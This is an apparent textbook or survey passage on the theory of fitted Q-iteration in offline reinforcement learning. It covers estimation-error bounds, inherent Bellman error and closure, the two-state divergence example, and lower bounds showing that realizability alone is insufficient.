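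Theorem 6.2 of Fan and colleagues bounds the one-step error of fitted Q-iteration with a single next state per transition. It applies to any fixed Q in F, provided that no function in F exceeds V_max in absolute value. For every δ > 0 and every τ between 0 and 1 (the paper writes ε for τ),

‖Q̂ - TQ‖_σ² ≤ (1+τ)² a_F² + c_1 V_max² log N_δ / (nτ) + c_2 V_max δ.

Here a_F is the inherent Bellman error, the largest approximation error over all starting functions in F, and c_1 and c_2 are unspecified constants. N_δ is a covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within δ of one of them at every state and action.

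The covering number extends an argument for finite classes to infinite ones. If F had only N members, one could bound the probability of a misleading sample for each member and add up the N probabilities. Since these probabilities shrink exponentially as n grows, the extra data needed for N functions instead of one is only about proportional to log N. In an infinite class, functions within δ of each other have almost the same loss, so the argument needs only one representative from each group. The term c_2 V_max δ accounts for the difference between a function and its representative.

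N_δ is easy to compute for functions that are constant on d cells and take values between -10 and 10. It takes 10/δ points to come within δ of every value in an interval of length 20, so N_δ = (10/δ)^d and log N_δ = d log(10/δ). The logarithm is proportional to the number of free parameters and grows slowly as δ shrinks, so one can set δ = 1/n, as Fan and colleagues do, which makes the last term negligible. With 20 cells and 10,000 transitions, log N_δ is then 230. If c_1 and τ were both 1, the bound on the estimation error would be 1.5, about seven times the 0.20 in the table. The bound captures the dependence on d/n up to a logarithm, but it uses V_max², whereas the error in the example depends on the variance of the labels, which is smaller.

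Munos and Szepesvári use a less demanding covering number, which requires functions to be close only on average over the sampled states. For many classes, it has a bound of the form (constant/δ)^D that does not depend on the number of samples. Here D is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary points. For a linear class, D is roughly the number of features.

The parameter τ divides the blame between the class and the data. A small τ leaves the approximation error almost unmagnified but inflates the estimation term by 1/τ. Write B for c_1 V_max² log N_δ / n and ignore the δ term. Setting τ = 1, as Fan and colleagues do, gives a one-step error of at most 2a_F + √B. If B is at most 2a_F², one can instead set τ = √B/(√2 a_F), which gives

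‖Q̂ - TQ‖_σ ≤ a_F + √(2B).

The factor of 2 on the approximation error is thus chosen for convenience. It matters when data are plentiful and the function class is poor, because a_F is then nearly the whole error and choosing τ = 1 doubles the bound on the final loss.

The theorem does not specify whether the inequality holds on average over samples or with high probability. It cannot hold for every sample, since an unrepresentative sample can give any method a poor fit. Because the right-hand side contains no failure probability, the most natural reading is a bound on the expected squared error. Such a bound is enough to control the expected loss of the final policy when each round uses new data. The loss is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the K rounds, and the weights do not depend on the data, so the expectation can be taken term by term. Bounding the largest of the K errors requires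 a further argument. Munos and Szepesvári use a high-probability bound with a failure probability of η/K in each round, so the bounds hold in all K rounds with probability at least 1-η. This adds log K to the logarithmic terms.

### Slow and fast rates

The five-step chain loses accuracy when it passes between the sample norm and the true norm. The squared sample norm is an average over N states, and such averages typically deviate from their expectations by an amount proportional to 1/√N. When the norm is near zero, a deviation of that size in its square leaves the norm itself uncertain by about N^(-1/4). This is called a slow rate. At a fast rate, the squared error shrinks as 1/N and the error itself as N^(-1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times the data at the fast rate and 10,000 times at the slow one.

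Chen and Jiang obtain the fast rate for fitted Q-iteration by comparing losses directly. For a candidate f in F, consider the difference between its loss and the loss of f* on one transition:

D = (f(s, a) - y)² - (f*(s, a) - y)² = (f - f*)(f + f* - 2y).

The expectation of D is x in the earlier decomposition. For the fitted function, the sample average of D is at most zero, since no function in F has a smaller loss on the data. So x can be large only if the sample average of D is far below its expectation.

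The factorisation shows why that is unlikely. If all values lie between 0 and V_max, |D| is at most 2V_max |f - f*|, so the variance of D is at most 4V_max² ‖f - f*‖_σ². When f is close to f*, their losses vary together across transitions, so most of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Since ‖f - f*‖_σ² is at most 2x + 4a², the variance is at most 8V_max²(x + 2a²).

Bernstein's inequality is a concentration bound that takes advantage of small variances. Let η be the allowed failure probability, and now let B = V_max² ln(|F|²/η)/n, where |F| is the number of functions in F, which Chen and Jiang assume to be finite. Applied to all candidates at once, the inequality gives

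x ≤ 4√(B(x + 2a²)) + 4B/3.

Suppose first that F contains the target, so a = 0. The unknown x appears on both sides of the inequality, but only under a square root on the right, so it cannot be much larger than B. Solving the quadratic in √x gives x ≤ 56B/3, which is proportional to 1/n. If we had used only the bound D ≤ V_max², the right-hand side would have been of order V_max√B, which gives the slow rate again.

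If a is positive, the solution contains a mixed term:

x ≤ 56B/3 + √(32B) a.

The mixed term falls only like n^(-1/2), so its square root has the slow rate of n^(-1/4). But it is a geometric mean of the other two parts of the error, up to a constant, so it never dominates both. Adding a² and taking the root gives

‖Q̂ - TQ‖_σ ≤ a + 4.33√B.

This bound has the same form as the one in Fan and colleagues' theorem with the best choice of τ. The mixed term allows a fast rate without multiplying the approximation error by a constant greater than one, which Munos and Szepesvári had expected to be necessary.

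When closure holds, a is zero in every round and the fast rate carries over to the final policy. Chen and Jiang show that a loss of at most ε V_max then requires a number of transitions of order

C ln(|F|/η) / (ε²(1-γ)⁴),

with C their concentrability coefficient. The fourth power arises because the loss contains 1/(1-γ)² and n enters only through its square root. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the requirement by 10,000, if nothing else changes. The class is much cheaper to enlarge, because a thousandfold increase in |F| adds only 6.9 to the logarithm. This asymmetry favours large classes as long as the enlargement does reduce the approximation error.

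### Fresh data and reused data

Every bound for a fixed Q requires Q to be independent of the transitions used in the regression, and drawing a new batch in each round guarantees this. Fan and colleagues analyze this version, so their n is the number of transitions per round, and K rounds use Kn transitions in total.

When all rounds use a single dataset, the labels may be biased conditional on Q, and errors from successive rounds can reinforce each other. For example, suppose a problem has a single state and action, the reward has standard deviation 1, γ = 0.99, and the algorithm runs for 459 rounds from a starting value of zero. If every round uses all n rewards, every round makes the same error, the difference between the sample mean and the true mean. The discounted errors add up to a total with standard deviation 99/√n. If each round uses a separate batch of n/459 rewards, the errors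 are independent and partly cancel, but each is about 21 times as large. The total then has standard deviation 152/√n, which is larger than with reuse because the partial cancellation doesn't make up for the larger individual errors.

For richer classes, the proof must rule out that the data are misleading for the same Q they were used to produce. This again takes a uniform bound, which must now hold for every pair of a fitted function f and a previous function g in F. Munos and Szepesvári obtain it by covering the set of all differences f - Tg. If a covering requires closeness everywhere, a covering of F also gives one of TF, because two functions that never differ by more than δ have Bellman updates that never differ by more than γδ. The logarithm of the covering number then at most doubles. Munos and Szepesvári's coverings require closeness only at the sampled states, so this argument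 fails, because Tg at a state depends on g at other states. They recover the argument for classes whose parameters control the function everywhere, such as linear functions of bounded features.

In Chen and Jiang's finite setting, the same idea means summing failure probabilities over all |F|² pairs, which gives the ln(|F|²/η) term in B. Compared with a bound for one fixed Q, this roughly doubles the logarithm and raises the estimation error by a factor of about 1.4. The result holds for every Q at once, so the number of rounds does not affect it. Splitting the same data into 459 separate batches would instead raise each round's estimation bound by a factor of about 21.

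For state values, Munos and Szepesvári show that, with the same total number of samples, reusing data gives a better bound than drawing fresh data if K exceeds the pseudo-dimension of a class of differences. The best K in their bounds grows like 1/(1-γ), so reuse has the advantage when γ is close to 1. Fresh batches have the better bound when the class is very flexible and the horizon is short. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may rank differently.

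Transitions within a dataset can also depend on one another, which is a separate issue from reuse. The bounds in this section all assume independent draws from σ, but recorded experience often consists of long trajectories in which each state follows from the last. Fan and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to a fixed dataset from a single trajectory, using existing techniques that require the dependence between states to fade quickly enough as the time between them grows.

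## Closure under the Bellman operator and the inherent Bellman error

The one-step bounds contain a_F, a maximum over all starting functions in F, because every target after the first depends on earlier fits. Changing the starting function or the sample of transitions changes the targets.

A guarantee given before a run has to account for how well F approximates every target that might arise, because the actual targets are not yet known. Jiang and Xie therefore replace the unknown Q_{k-1} with an arbitrary member of F. This is valid because every regression returns a member of F, and it makes the condition independent of the data. However, the condition also covers functions that the algorithm may never produce.

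### Realizability, closure and the final bound

A class F satisfies realizability if it contains Q*. It satisfies closure, or Bellman completeness, if Tf lies in F for every f in F, which in symbols is TF ⊆ F. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from closure:

a_F = d(TF, F) = sup_{g in F} inf_{f in F} ‖f - Tg‖_σ.

The supremum over g is the error for the target that F approximates worst. Under closure, every target lies in F, so a_F = 0. Using the largest-difference norm instead gives a value at least as large. Chen and Jiang measure violations of closure by the squared σ-norm, so 0.01 in their notation corresponds to an inherent Bellman error of 0.1 here.

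If s_n bounds the estimation error in every round, each one-step error is at most a_F + s_n. Substituting this for ε_max in the error-propagation theorem of Fan and colleagues turns the regression part of the bound into

2φγ/(1-γ)² · (a_F + s_n).

More data reduces s_n, but neither more data nor more rounds reduces a_F.

Theorem 2 of Munos and Szepesvári gives a bound with the same structure for state values. The number of rounds needed to bring the remainder below ε grows only like log(1/ε), and the number of samples grows like a power of 1/ε. Under their stricter condition on single transitions, the theorem bounds the loss at the worst starting state, although the regressions control only average errors. Because d(TF, F) remains in the bound, Munos and Szepesvári regard the algorithm with a fixed class as inconsistent, meaning that its loss need not vanish as the data grow.

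### A larger class can be worse

In a problem with one state, one action, reward 0 and γ = 0.9, a Q-function is a single number q, and Tq = 0.9q, so Q* = 0. All four classes below contain 0 and therefore satisfy realizability.

| Class | Inherent Bellman error | Limit of the fits, starting from the largest member |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 1} | 0.1 | 1 |
| {0, 1, 10} | 1 | 10 |
| all numbers from 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

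The class {0} is closed because T leaves 0 unchanged. Adding 1 breaks closure because T maps 1 to 0.9, and the nearest member of the class is 1, which is 0.1 away. Adding 10 as well raises the inherent Bellman error from 0.1 to 1, because T maps 10 to 9 and the nearest member is 10. Including every number from 0 to 10 restores closure, because T maps that interval onto the numbers from 0 to 9, which are all in the class.

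With the class {0, 1, 10}, a run that starts from 10 computes the label 9, returns 10, the nearest available value, and repeats this forever. Its error of 10 equals a_F/(1-γ), the maximum allowed by the recursion for the largest error. A run that starts from 0 with the same class makes no error, so the inherent Bellman error can greatly overstate the error in a particular run.

The error does no harm yet because the problem has only one action. Now suppose we add a starting state with two actions. The first gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, and the second gives no reward and leads to the original state. We let the enlarged class allow any values for these two actions. If the value of the original state is stuck at 10, the second action appears to be worth 9, so the greedy policy takes it and loses 5. With {0, 1} for the original state, the second action eventually appears to be worth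 at most 0.9, so the policy correctly takes the first.

Adding a function to the class provides a new candidate for approximating the existing targets, but it also adds a new target, the function's own Bellman update. Realizability involves only the fixed function Q*, so adding functions never harms it. Jiang and Xie note that this difference makes choosing a model harder than in supervised learning, where someone whose model underfits can switch to a richer class knowing that its best approximation will be at least as good. In fitted Q-iteration, the richer class may violate closure more than the original did.

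### How closure relates to realizability

Chen and Jiang observe that closure implies realizability for a finite class F. If F is closed, then for any f in F, the functions f, Tf, T²f, … all lie in F, and each is at most γ times as far from Q* as the one before. The distances strictly decrease until the sequence reaches Q*, so no function can repeat before then. Because F is finite, the sequence must reach Q*, so Q* is in F.

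An infinite class can be closed without containing Q*. In the one-state problem, where Q* is 0, the numbers greater than 0 and up to 10 form such a class, because multiplying any of them by 0.9 gives another number in the class. The class still contains functions arbitrarily close to Q*. More generally, if the inherent Bellman error in the largest-difference norm is a, repeatedly taking a best approximation to the latest target eventually gives functions within a/(1-γ) of Q*, up to an arbitrarily small amount. A low inherent Bellman error therefore implies approximate realizability. The converse fails because the class {0, 1, 10} contains Q* but has an inherent Bellman error of 1.

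One way to repair a class is to add the missing targets, then the targets of those additions, and so on. Starting from {0, 1, 10}, k rounds of additions bring in 9, 8.1 and so on down to 10 × 0.9^k. The inherent Bellman error is then at most 0.9^k, which is below 0.01 for k = 44. This procedure requires knowledge of T, but Jiang and Xie describe a version for a learner who knows only that the true decision process belongs to a finite set of candidates. Each round adds the Bellman updates of all current members under every candidate. (They present it for the operator of one policy, but T is also a contraction, so the same argument applies.)

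The number of rounds needed is on the order of 1/(1-γ). With 1,000 candidates, each round multiplies the size of the class by at most 1,001, so 100 rounds add at most 691 to its natural logarithm. Data requirements depend on the logarithm, so they increase only moderately for such a huge class. However, the class is then a list of functions with no structure that a regression could exploit. Linear and piecewise-constant classes are much easier to fit, but they are closed only in certain decision processes.

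### Tables and groups of states

The class of all functions with values between -V_max and V_max is closed under the Bellman operator T, because if |Q| never exceeds V_max, then |TQ| never exceeds R_max + γV_max, which equals V_max. With finitely many states and actions, each function in this class is a table with one entry per state-action pair. The class has no approximation error, but every entry needs its own data.

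Dividing the states into groups and using one value per group and action gives a smaller class. Chen and Jiang prove (Proposition 9) that this class is closed exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. This means that, for every action, any two states in the same group have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each group. In the warehouse example, one could group states that differ only in the colour of the boxes if colour affects neither profit nor demand.

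A bisimulation implies closure. If a function f is constant on each group for each action, the maximum of f over actions at a next state depends only on that state's group. For any given action, two states in the same group have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each group, so they have equal values of Tf. Tf is therefore also constant on each group for each action.

The converse follows from choosing particular functions f. If f is zero everywhere, Tf is the expected reward, so closure requires expected rewards to agree within groups. Suppose that two states in one group have different probabilities of reaching some group under an action a. Let f equal V_max on every group that the first state is more likely to reach than the second, and 0 on the rest. The expected best next value is then larger from the first state. Since the expected rewards agree, Tf differs between the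 two states, and the class is not closed.

Chen and Jiang also quantify how much an imperfect grouping costs, for rewards between 0 and R_max and values between 0 and V_max. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward between two states in the same group, under the same action. Let ε_P be the corresponding difference in transitions, obtained by adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities of reaching each group. The inherent Bellman error in the largest-difference norm then satisfies

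max(ε_R/2, γε_P V_max/4) ≤ d_∞(TF, F) ≤ ε_R/2 + γε_P V_max/4.

The bounds do not coincide because differences in reward and in transitions can partly cancel.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, so that V_max = 10. Suppose that rewards agree within groups, and that the worst mismatch is between two states that move to group A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise to group B. Then ε_P = 0.2 and the inherent Bellman error is 0.45. Multiplying this error by 180 gives a loss bound of 81, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is informative only when ε_P is below about 0.025. Since V_max itself contains a factor of 1/(1-γ), the contribution of mismatched transitions to the loss bound scales as 1/(1-γ)³.

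Some groupings work well even though they are far from a bisimulation. Suppose state x gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while state y gives no reward and leads to a state z, which gives a reward of 1/0.9 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, x and y have the same optimal value, 1. Grouping them violates the reward condition, so the inherent Bellman error is at least 0.5. Starting from zero, the first fit assigns the group the average of 1 and 0. From the second round on, both labels are 1 and the fit is exact.

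This happens more generally when all states in a group have the same optimal Q-values. Chen and Jiang show that fitted Q-iteration with a grouped class is equivalent to value iteration in a smaller decision process estimated from the grouped data. If grouped states share their optimal Q-values, the smaller process has the same optimal Q-values, apart from sampling error. Closure is therefore sufficient for fitted Q-iteration to succeed, but not necessary.

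### Linear decision processes

A linear class consists of the functions x(s, a)·θ, where x(s, a) is a vector of d given features and θ is a vector of coefficients. It is closed in a linear decision process, where the same features describe both transitions and rewards:

P(s' | s, a) = x(s, a)·ψ(s') and r(s, a) = x(s, a)·θ_r.

Here ψ(s') is a vector of d numbers for each next state. Such a process arises, for example, when every action triggers one of d hidden events, each with its own distribution over next states. The features are then the probabilities of the events. The broader term "low-rank decision process" also covers the case where suitable features exist but the learner does not know them.

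Substituting the two formulas into the Bellman operator gives

(Tf)(s, a) = x(s, a)·[ θ_r + γ Σ_{s'} ψ(s') max_{a'} f(s', a') ].

The vector in brackets does not depend on s or a, so Tf is linear in the features. The derivation doesn't use the form of f, so the operator maps every bounded function to a linear one. Closure requires this only for linear f. Enlarging the class also cannot break closure, because any class that contains all linear functions of x contains every possible target. Jiang and Xie use this fact when the features are unknown but belong to a known collection. In that case, the union of the linear classes for all features in the collection is closed.

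In other problems, a linear class with unlimited coefficients can have an infinite inherent Bellman error. If the class cannot represent the expected best next value under some f, then multiplying f by 100 multiplies this error by 100. Munos and Szepesvári note that the inherent Bellman error is infinite in the standard examples where fitted value iteration diverges. Analyses therefore restrict the class to functions with bounded values. A bound of V_max preserves closure, since T maps functions within this bound to functions within the same bound. A bound on the coefficients may break closure, because the coefficients may grow after an update even when the values do not.

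### Closure without a linear decision process

Closure requires T to map linear functions to linear functions, but puts no condition on how T acts on other functions. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) studies undiscounted episodes of H steps, with a separate linear class for each step. Closure then means that the Bellman operator maps the class for step t+1 into the class for step t. The paper shows that every linear decision process meets this condition, and so do some processes that are not linear.

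Their example is a walk along a line. The walker starts in the middle, with N states on each side, and can move left, move right or stay. Only the two ends give rewards, and the episode is just long enough to reach one of them, so a walker who stays put or turns back even once gets no reward. Two features are enough. The first equals 1 for a step to the right by a walker who has always moved right, and the second equals 1 for a step to the left by a walker who has always moved left. Both are 0 otherwise.

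If a function assigns values θ_1 and θ_2 to these steps at time t+1, its Bellman update assigns max(0, θ_1) and max(0, θ_2) to the corresponding steps at time t. All other steps have value 0, so the update is linear in the two features and the inherent Bellman error is zero. However, a small number of features cannot represent the transitions, because under the policy that always stays put, the transition matrix is the identity, whose rank equals the number of states.

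The distinction matters for algorithms that modify a fitted function before computing the next labels, for instance by clipping its values or adding a bonus for unexplored actions. In a linear decision process, the next target is linear regardless of the modification. If the only assumption is zero inherent Bellman error, the modified function may lie outside F, and F may then be unable to represent its target. Zanette and colleagues therefore build exploration into the choice of coefficients, which keeps every function linear.

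Their analysis also covers positive inherent Bellman errors. If I is the error in the maximum norm and each step has d features, their exploration algorithm loses on the order of H√d · I per episode in the long run, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) likewise finds that the inherent error adds terms to the total loss that grow linearly with the number of rounds. Collecting new data during learning does not remove this part of the loss.

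### Closure for a single policy

To estimate the value of a fixed policy π, one can run the same sequence of regressions with T^π, the policy's Bellman operator, in place of T. The corresponding condition is that T^πf lies in F for every f in F. Jiang and Xie use this condition to analyse policy evaluation and require closure under T for fitted Q-iteration.

Tf = T^πf when π is greedy for f, so a class that is closed under T^π for every policy π is also closed under T. Closure under T^π for only one particular policy does not guarantee this. Linear decision processes have closure under T^π for every policy, since the derivation above still works when a policy's average replaces the maximum.

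A function class can contain the Q-function of every policy and still not be closed under T. In an example from Zanette and colleagues, every state has two actions with identical effects and no reward, but their single feature is +1 for one action and -1 for the other. Every function in the class therefore gives the two actions opposite values. The class contains the Q-function of every policy, because all of them are zero. Under a policy that picks each action with equal probability, the opposite values cancel, so the target is zero and lies in the class. Under T, however, a function with values +1 and -1 produces a target of 1 for both actions. The best approximation in the class is zero, with an error of 1.

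Closure under T can also hold without closure under every T^π. Zanette and colleagues describe two corridors in which the controller has no choice until the last state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The features do not distinguish between the corridors. Since T takes the maximum at the end of both, its targets are the same in each corridor, and the class is closed. A policy that takes the rewarding action in only one corridor has values of 1 along that corridor and 0 along the other, so the class does not contain its Q-function. They therefore suggest using approximate value iteration when the inherent Bellman error is zero, and approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, when the class contains the Q-function of every policy.

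## What goes wrong when the class contains the answer but is not closed

Fitted Q-iteration can diverge even when F contains Q*, the data cover every state and the labels have no noise. The standard example has two states and one parameter. Other algorithms solve it easily, so for many years it was unclear whether a better algorithm could always succeed with such a class. Results from 2020 and 2021 show that no algorithm can.

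### The two-state example

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, describe a problem with two states, x_1 and x_2, and no decisions to make. Both states always lead to x_2, and every reward is zero, so the true value of each state is zero. The class assigns θ to x_1 and 2θ to x_2, for any number θ, so it contains the true values at θ = 0.

Suppose the two states are equally common in the data. The label is 2γθ at both of them, because both lead to x_2. The regression therefore picks the θ' that minimises

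(θ' - 2γθ)² + (2θ' - 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5θ' = 6γθ, or θ' = 1.2γθ. If γ is above 5/6, the parameter grows without limit from any starting value except zero. At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies it by 1.08, so 50 rounds multiply it by about 47.

| Round | Exact value iteration (x_1, x_2) | Fitted values (x_1, x_2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.08, 2.16 |
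| 10 | 0.70, 0.70 | 2.2, 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.01, 0.01 | 47, 94 |

The labels are equal at the two states, but every function in the class gives x_2 twice the value of x_1. Least squares therefore sets x_1 too low and x_2 too high, at 2.4γθ instead of 2γθ. The overestimate at x_2 carries into the next round because x_2 supplies all the labels. *TD Convergence* (2023) describes the same mechanism in a variant with a third, terminal state, where the values of x_1 and x_2 share a parameter, so any change to the estimate at x_1 also changes the estimate at x_2. The growth factor depends on how common each state is in the data, and would be only γ with all the weight on x_2.

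The fit misses its target by 0.8γ|θ| at x_1 and by 0.4γ|θ| at x_2, which gives a root-mean-square error of √0.4 γ|θ|, or about 0.63γ|θ|. The labels are exact, so all of this is approximation error. The error grows in proportion to |θ|, so the inherent Bellman error of the unrestricted class is infinite.

When γ is below 5/6, the iteration converges to zero, but more slowly than exact value iteration. At γ = 0.8, each round multiplies the error by 0.96 instead of 0.8, so reducing the error to one per cent of its initial value takes 113 rounds instead of 21.

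Restricting the class to bounded values makes the inherent Bellman error finite but does not repair the algorithm. If θ is restricted to between -B and B, with γ still 0.9, a run that starts from a positive θ grows until it reaches B. It stays there because the unrestricted minimizer is 1.08B and the closest permitted value is B, so the iteration converges to the wrong answer. If the user knows only that rewards are at most 1 in size, the usual cap on values is V_max = 10, which allows θ up to 5. The estimate for x_2 then settles at 10, the largest value possible in any problem with such rewards. The error bounds still hold, but they are uninformative because the inherent Bellman error is about 0.58B.

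Tsitsiklis and Van Roy mention an earlier example by Dimitri Bertsekas in which the parameters converge to a poor approximation even though the class contains a good one. They also note that least-squares value iteration can produce poor policies in problems with several actions, even when the class contains the optimal values.

Small gradient steps do not prevent the divergence. In an experiment in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023), Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.01 diverges on this problem at γ = 0.9. Averaged over the two states, each step adds 0.01 × (3γ - 2.5)θ to the parameter, an increase of 0.2 per cent.

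### Other methods solve the same problem

In this example, the class and the data are enough to find the right answer. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, applies two other methods to it. The first solves for the function that a round of fitting would leave unchanged. Here that means solving θ = 1.2γθ, whose only solution is zero unless γ = 5/6. The second minimises the Bellman residual ‖f - Tf‖_σ, the distance between a function and its Bellman update. At γ = 0.9 this distance is 0.58|θ|, which is also smallest at zero. Scherrer proves that, for linear classes and a fixed policy, both methods recover the true value function whenever the class contains it and the first method's equation has a unique solution.

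Scherrer also splits the squared Bellman residual into two parts. One is the squared distance between f and the result of fitting its update. The other is the squared distance between Tf and that fit, which is the approximation error of the round. In the example with γ = 0.9, the split is

0.34θ² = 0.016θ² + 0.324θ².

A user who monitors only how much the function changes from round to round sees only the 0.016θ² part, which is less than five per cent of the total. When the class is closed, the other part is zero, so a small change between rounds implies a small residual.

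Solving for the fixed point directly is less reliable when the class does not contain the answer. Suppose x_1 gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.83. The true values are then 1 and 0, and the best θ is 0.2, but the fixed point is θ = 50. Minimising the residual avoids this large error. In the two-state problem the transitions are deterministic, so each label equals the exact Bellman update. But when transitions are random, using the same function in the label and the prediction adds the variance term that Fan and colleagues describe, which can move the minimum away from Q*.

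### The conjecture of Chen and Jiang

Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can learn efficiently when the only guarantees are that F contains Q* and that the concentrability coefficient C is small. Specifically, they conjectured that for some family of problems, the number of transitions required exceeds every polynomial in C, ln |F|, 1/(1-γ), and the inverses of the desired accuracy and the failure probability.

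In the conjecture, the learner sees only the values f(s, a) that the functions in F assign at a state s, not the state itself. Chen and Jiang add this restriction because a learner that knows the family could otherwise ignore F and estimate the transition probabilities.

They also show that two natural ways of proving such a result must fail. One is to use a number of problems that grows exponentially, as lower bounds in learning theory often do, so that its logarithm stays moderate. But a learner given the list of problems can build the same two classes as in the tree example (the optimal Q-functions and their Bellman updates). A minimax algorithm that uses both classes then needs a number of transitions proportional to C times the logarithm of the number of problems, so a proof can work only if even that logarithm is large.

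With uniform data, a hard problem must also have very many states, because the amount of data needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The learner can safely merge all states to which every member of F assigns the same values, since F contains Q* and these states therefore share their optimal Q-values.

### A family that defeats every algorithm

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved the conjecture with a family that meets both requirements. Its theorem is stronger than the conjecture in that it also covers learners that observe the states themselves.

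Every problem in the family begins in the same state with a choice between two actions. The safe action leads to a state W that gives a known reward of 3γ/8 at every step. The risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, drawn at random from a subset that the paper calls planted. A planted state leads with probability α to a state X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state Y, which gives no reward. The learner therefore only has to find out whether α is large enough to justify the risky action.

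No policy can reach the unplanted intermediate states. From these, the next state is Z with probability β and Y otherwise. The problems belong to two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, probability of moving from a planted state to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, probability of moving from an unplanted state to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
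| Better first action | safe | risky |

The reward at Z is always α/β, so planted and unplanted states have the same value. Q* therefore depends on the group but not on which states are planted, and F needs only two functions, f_A and f_B. These are also the Q-functions of every policy, because the choice of action matters only at the start.

Half of the data come from uniformly drawn intermediate states, one eighth from the starting state, and the rest from W, X and Y. Under any policy and at any time step, each state-action pair is at most 16 times as likely as in the data, so C = 16. No policy reaches Z, so the data need not contain any transitions that start there, and the learner never observes the one reward that differs between the groups.

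The transitions do not reveal the answer either, because the probabilities of reaching X, Z and Y from a randomly chosen intermediate state are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2 in both groups. To estimate α, the learner has to know which states are planted. One way to find out is to wait until a state reached by the risky action in one transition is also the starting state of another. With n transitions and N intermediate states, the expected number of such matches is n²/(32N). For a trillion intermediate states, this number reaches 1 at about 5.7 million transitions.

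The proven bound is lower than this. Foster and colleagues show that with S states and at most (S-5)^{1/3}/20 transitions, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least γ²/(32(1-γ)) on some problem in the family. This bound is a quarter of the difference in value between the two first actions. For a trillion states, the result covers at most 500 transitions, but this maximum grows without limit as states are added, while C stays at 16 and ln |F| at 0.69.

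Fitted Q-iteration does worse still, because it fails on this family even with unlimited data. Suppose the true problem is in group B and the run starts from f_A. The exact update of f_A is γ/(2(1-γ)) at planted states and γ/(6(1-γ)) at unplanted ones. Since a quarter of the states are planted, the average is γ/(4(1-γ)), which is the value f_A assigns to intermediate states. The update also agrees with f_A everywhere else in the data, so the regression returns f_A again. A run that starts from f_B in group A likewise stays at f_B, so the final policy depends only on the starting function.

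This calculation also shows why closure fails. The update of f_A depends on which states are planted, so a class that is closed for every problem in group B must contain a separate function for each planted subset. The logarithm of the number of subsets is about 0.56 times the number of intermediate states. The usual guarantee under closure then requires data proportional to the number of states, which is consistent with the lower bound.

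### The role of unreachable states

The example depends on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that the data include states that no policy can reach. If all the intermediate states in the data were planted, estimating α would be trivial. A learner that could choose its own actions could also estimate α easily by taking the risky action repeatedly and averaging the rewards, and the number of trials it needs does not depend on the number of states.

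One might object that real data come from policies, so they cannot contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore give another construction in which the data are a mixture of distributions that policies generate. It stacks many layers of intermediate states, and unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next. Every state is now reachable, but the probability of reaching Z shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so Z almost never appears in the data. Up to a constant, the number of transitions required is at least the smallest of

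S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32} and 2^{1/(1-γ)}.

This result is weaker when coverage is good. At C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, 2^{C/32} is only 4. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm for data generated by policies when C is a moderate constant. Both constructions also give the learner separate transitions, and Foster and colleagues ask whether complete trajectories would avoid the difficulty.

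### Exponential data requirements for linear classes

A weaker notion of coverage for linear classes requires only that the data vary enough in every direction of feature space. In ordinary linear regression with d features, this coverage lets least squares determine all d coefficients and predict accurately at inputs that never appeared in the data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that it is not enough for sequential problems, even if the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features.

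In undiscounted episodes of H steps, estimating the value of a policy to within a constant can require on the order of (d/2)^H transitions, even when the features have length at most 1 and the data are spread as evenly over the d directions as such features allow.

Let m = d/2. Each step of the episode has m ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's special state, and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same index. An episode that begins in a special state passes only through special states. The data contain only transitions from ordinary states. Under action 1, each ordinary state has its own feature direction, and the feature vector of the special state is the sum of these m directions divided by √m.

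Suppose the estimated value of the next special state is v. Every ordinary state then gets the value v for action 1, since there is no intermediate reward. Linearity forces the current special state to have the value √m v. Its true Bellman update is R + v, where the reward R is chosen so that the two values agree when v is correct. But if v is off by δ, the linear prediction is off by √m δ, whereas the exact update would be off by only δ. Because the class is not closed, the error grows by a factor of √m at every step. The error grows the same way in the two-state example, but by a much smaller factor.

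Only the last step's rewards are informative. They are 1 or -1, with a mean of either 0 or m^{-H/2}. This difference grows by a factor of √m with each step back, so the policy's value at the first step is either 0 or 1. With d = 20 and H = 10, there are only 110 states, but the learner must distinguish a mean of 0.00001 from 0, which takes on the order of 10^10 observations. A better estimator cannot help, because the data contain no other evidence.

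The result also applies to choosing policies, not only to evaluating them. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. A learner that cannot tell whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1 cannot choose reliably between them.

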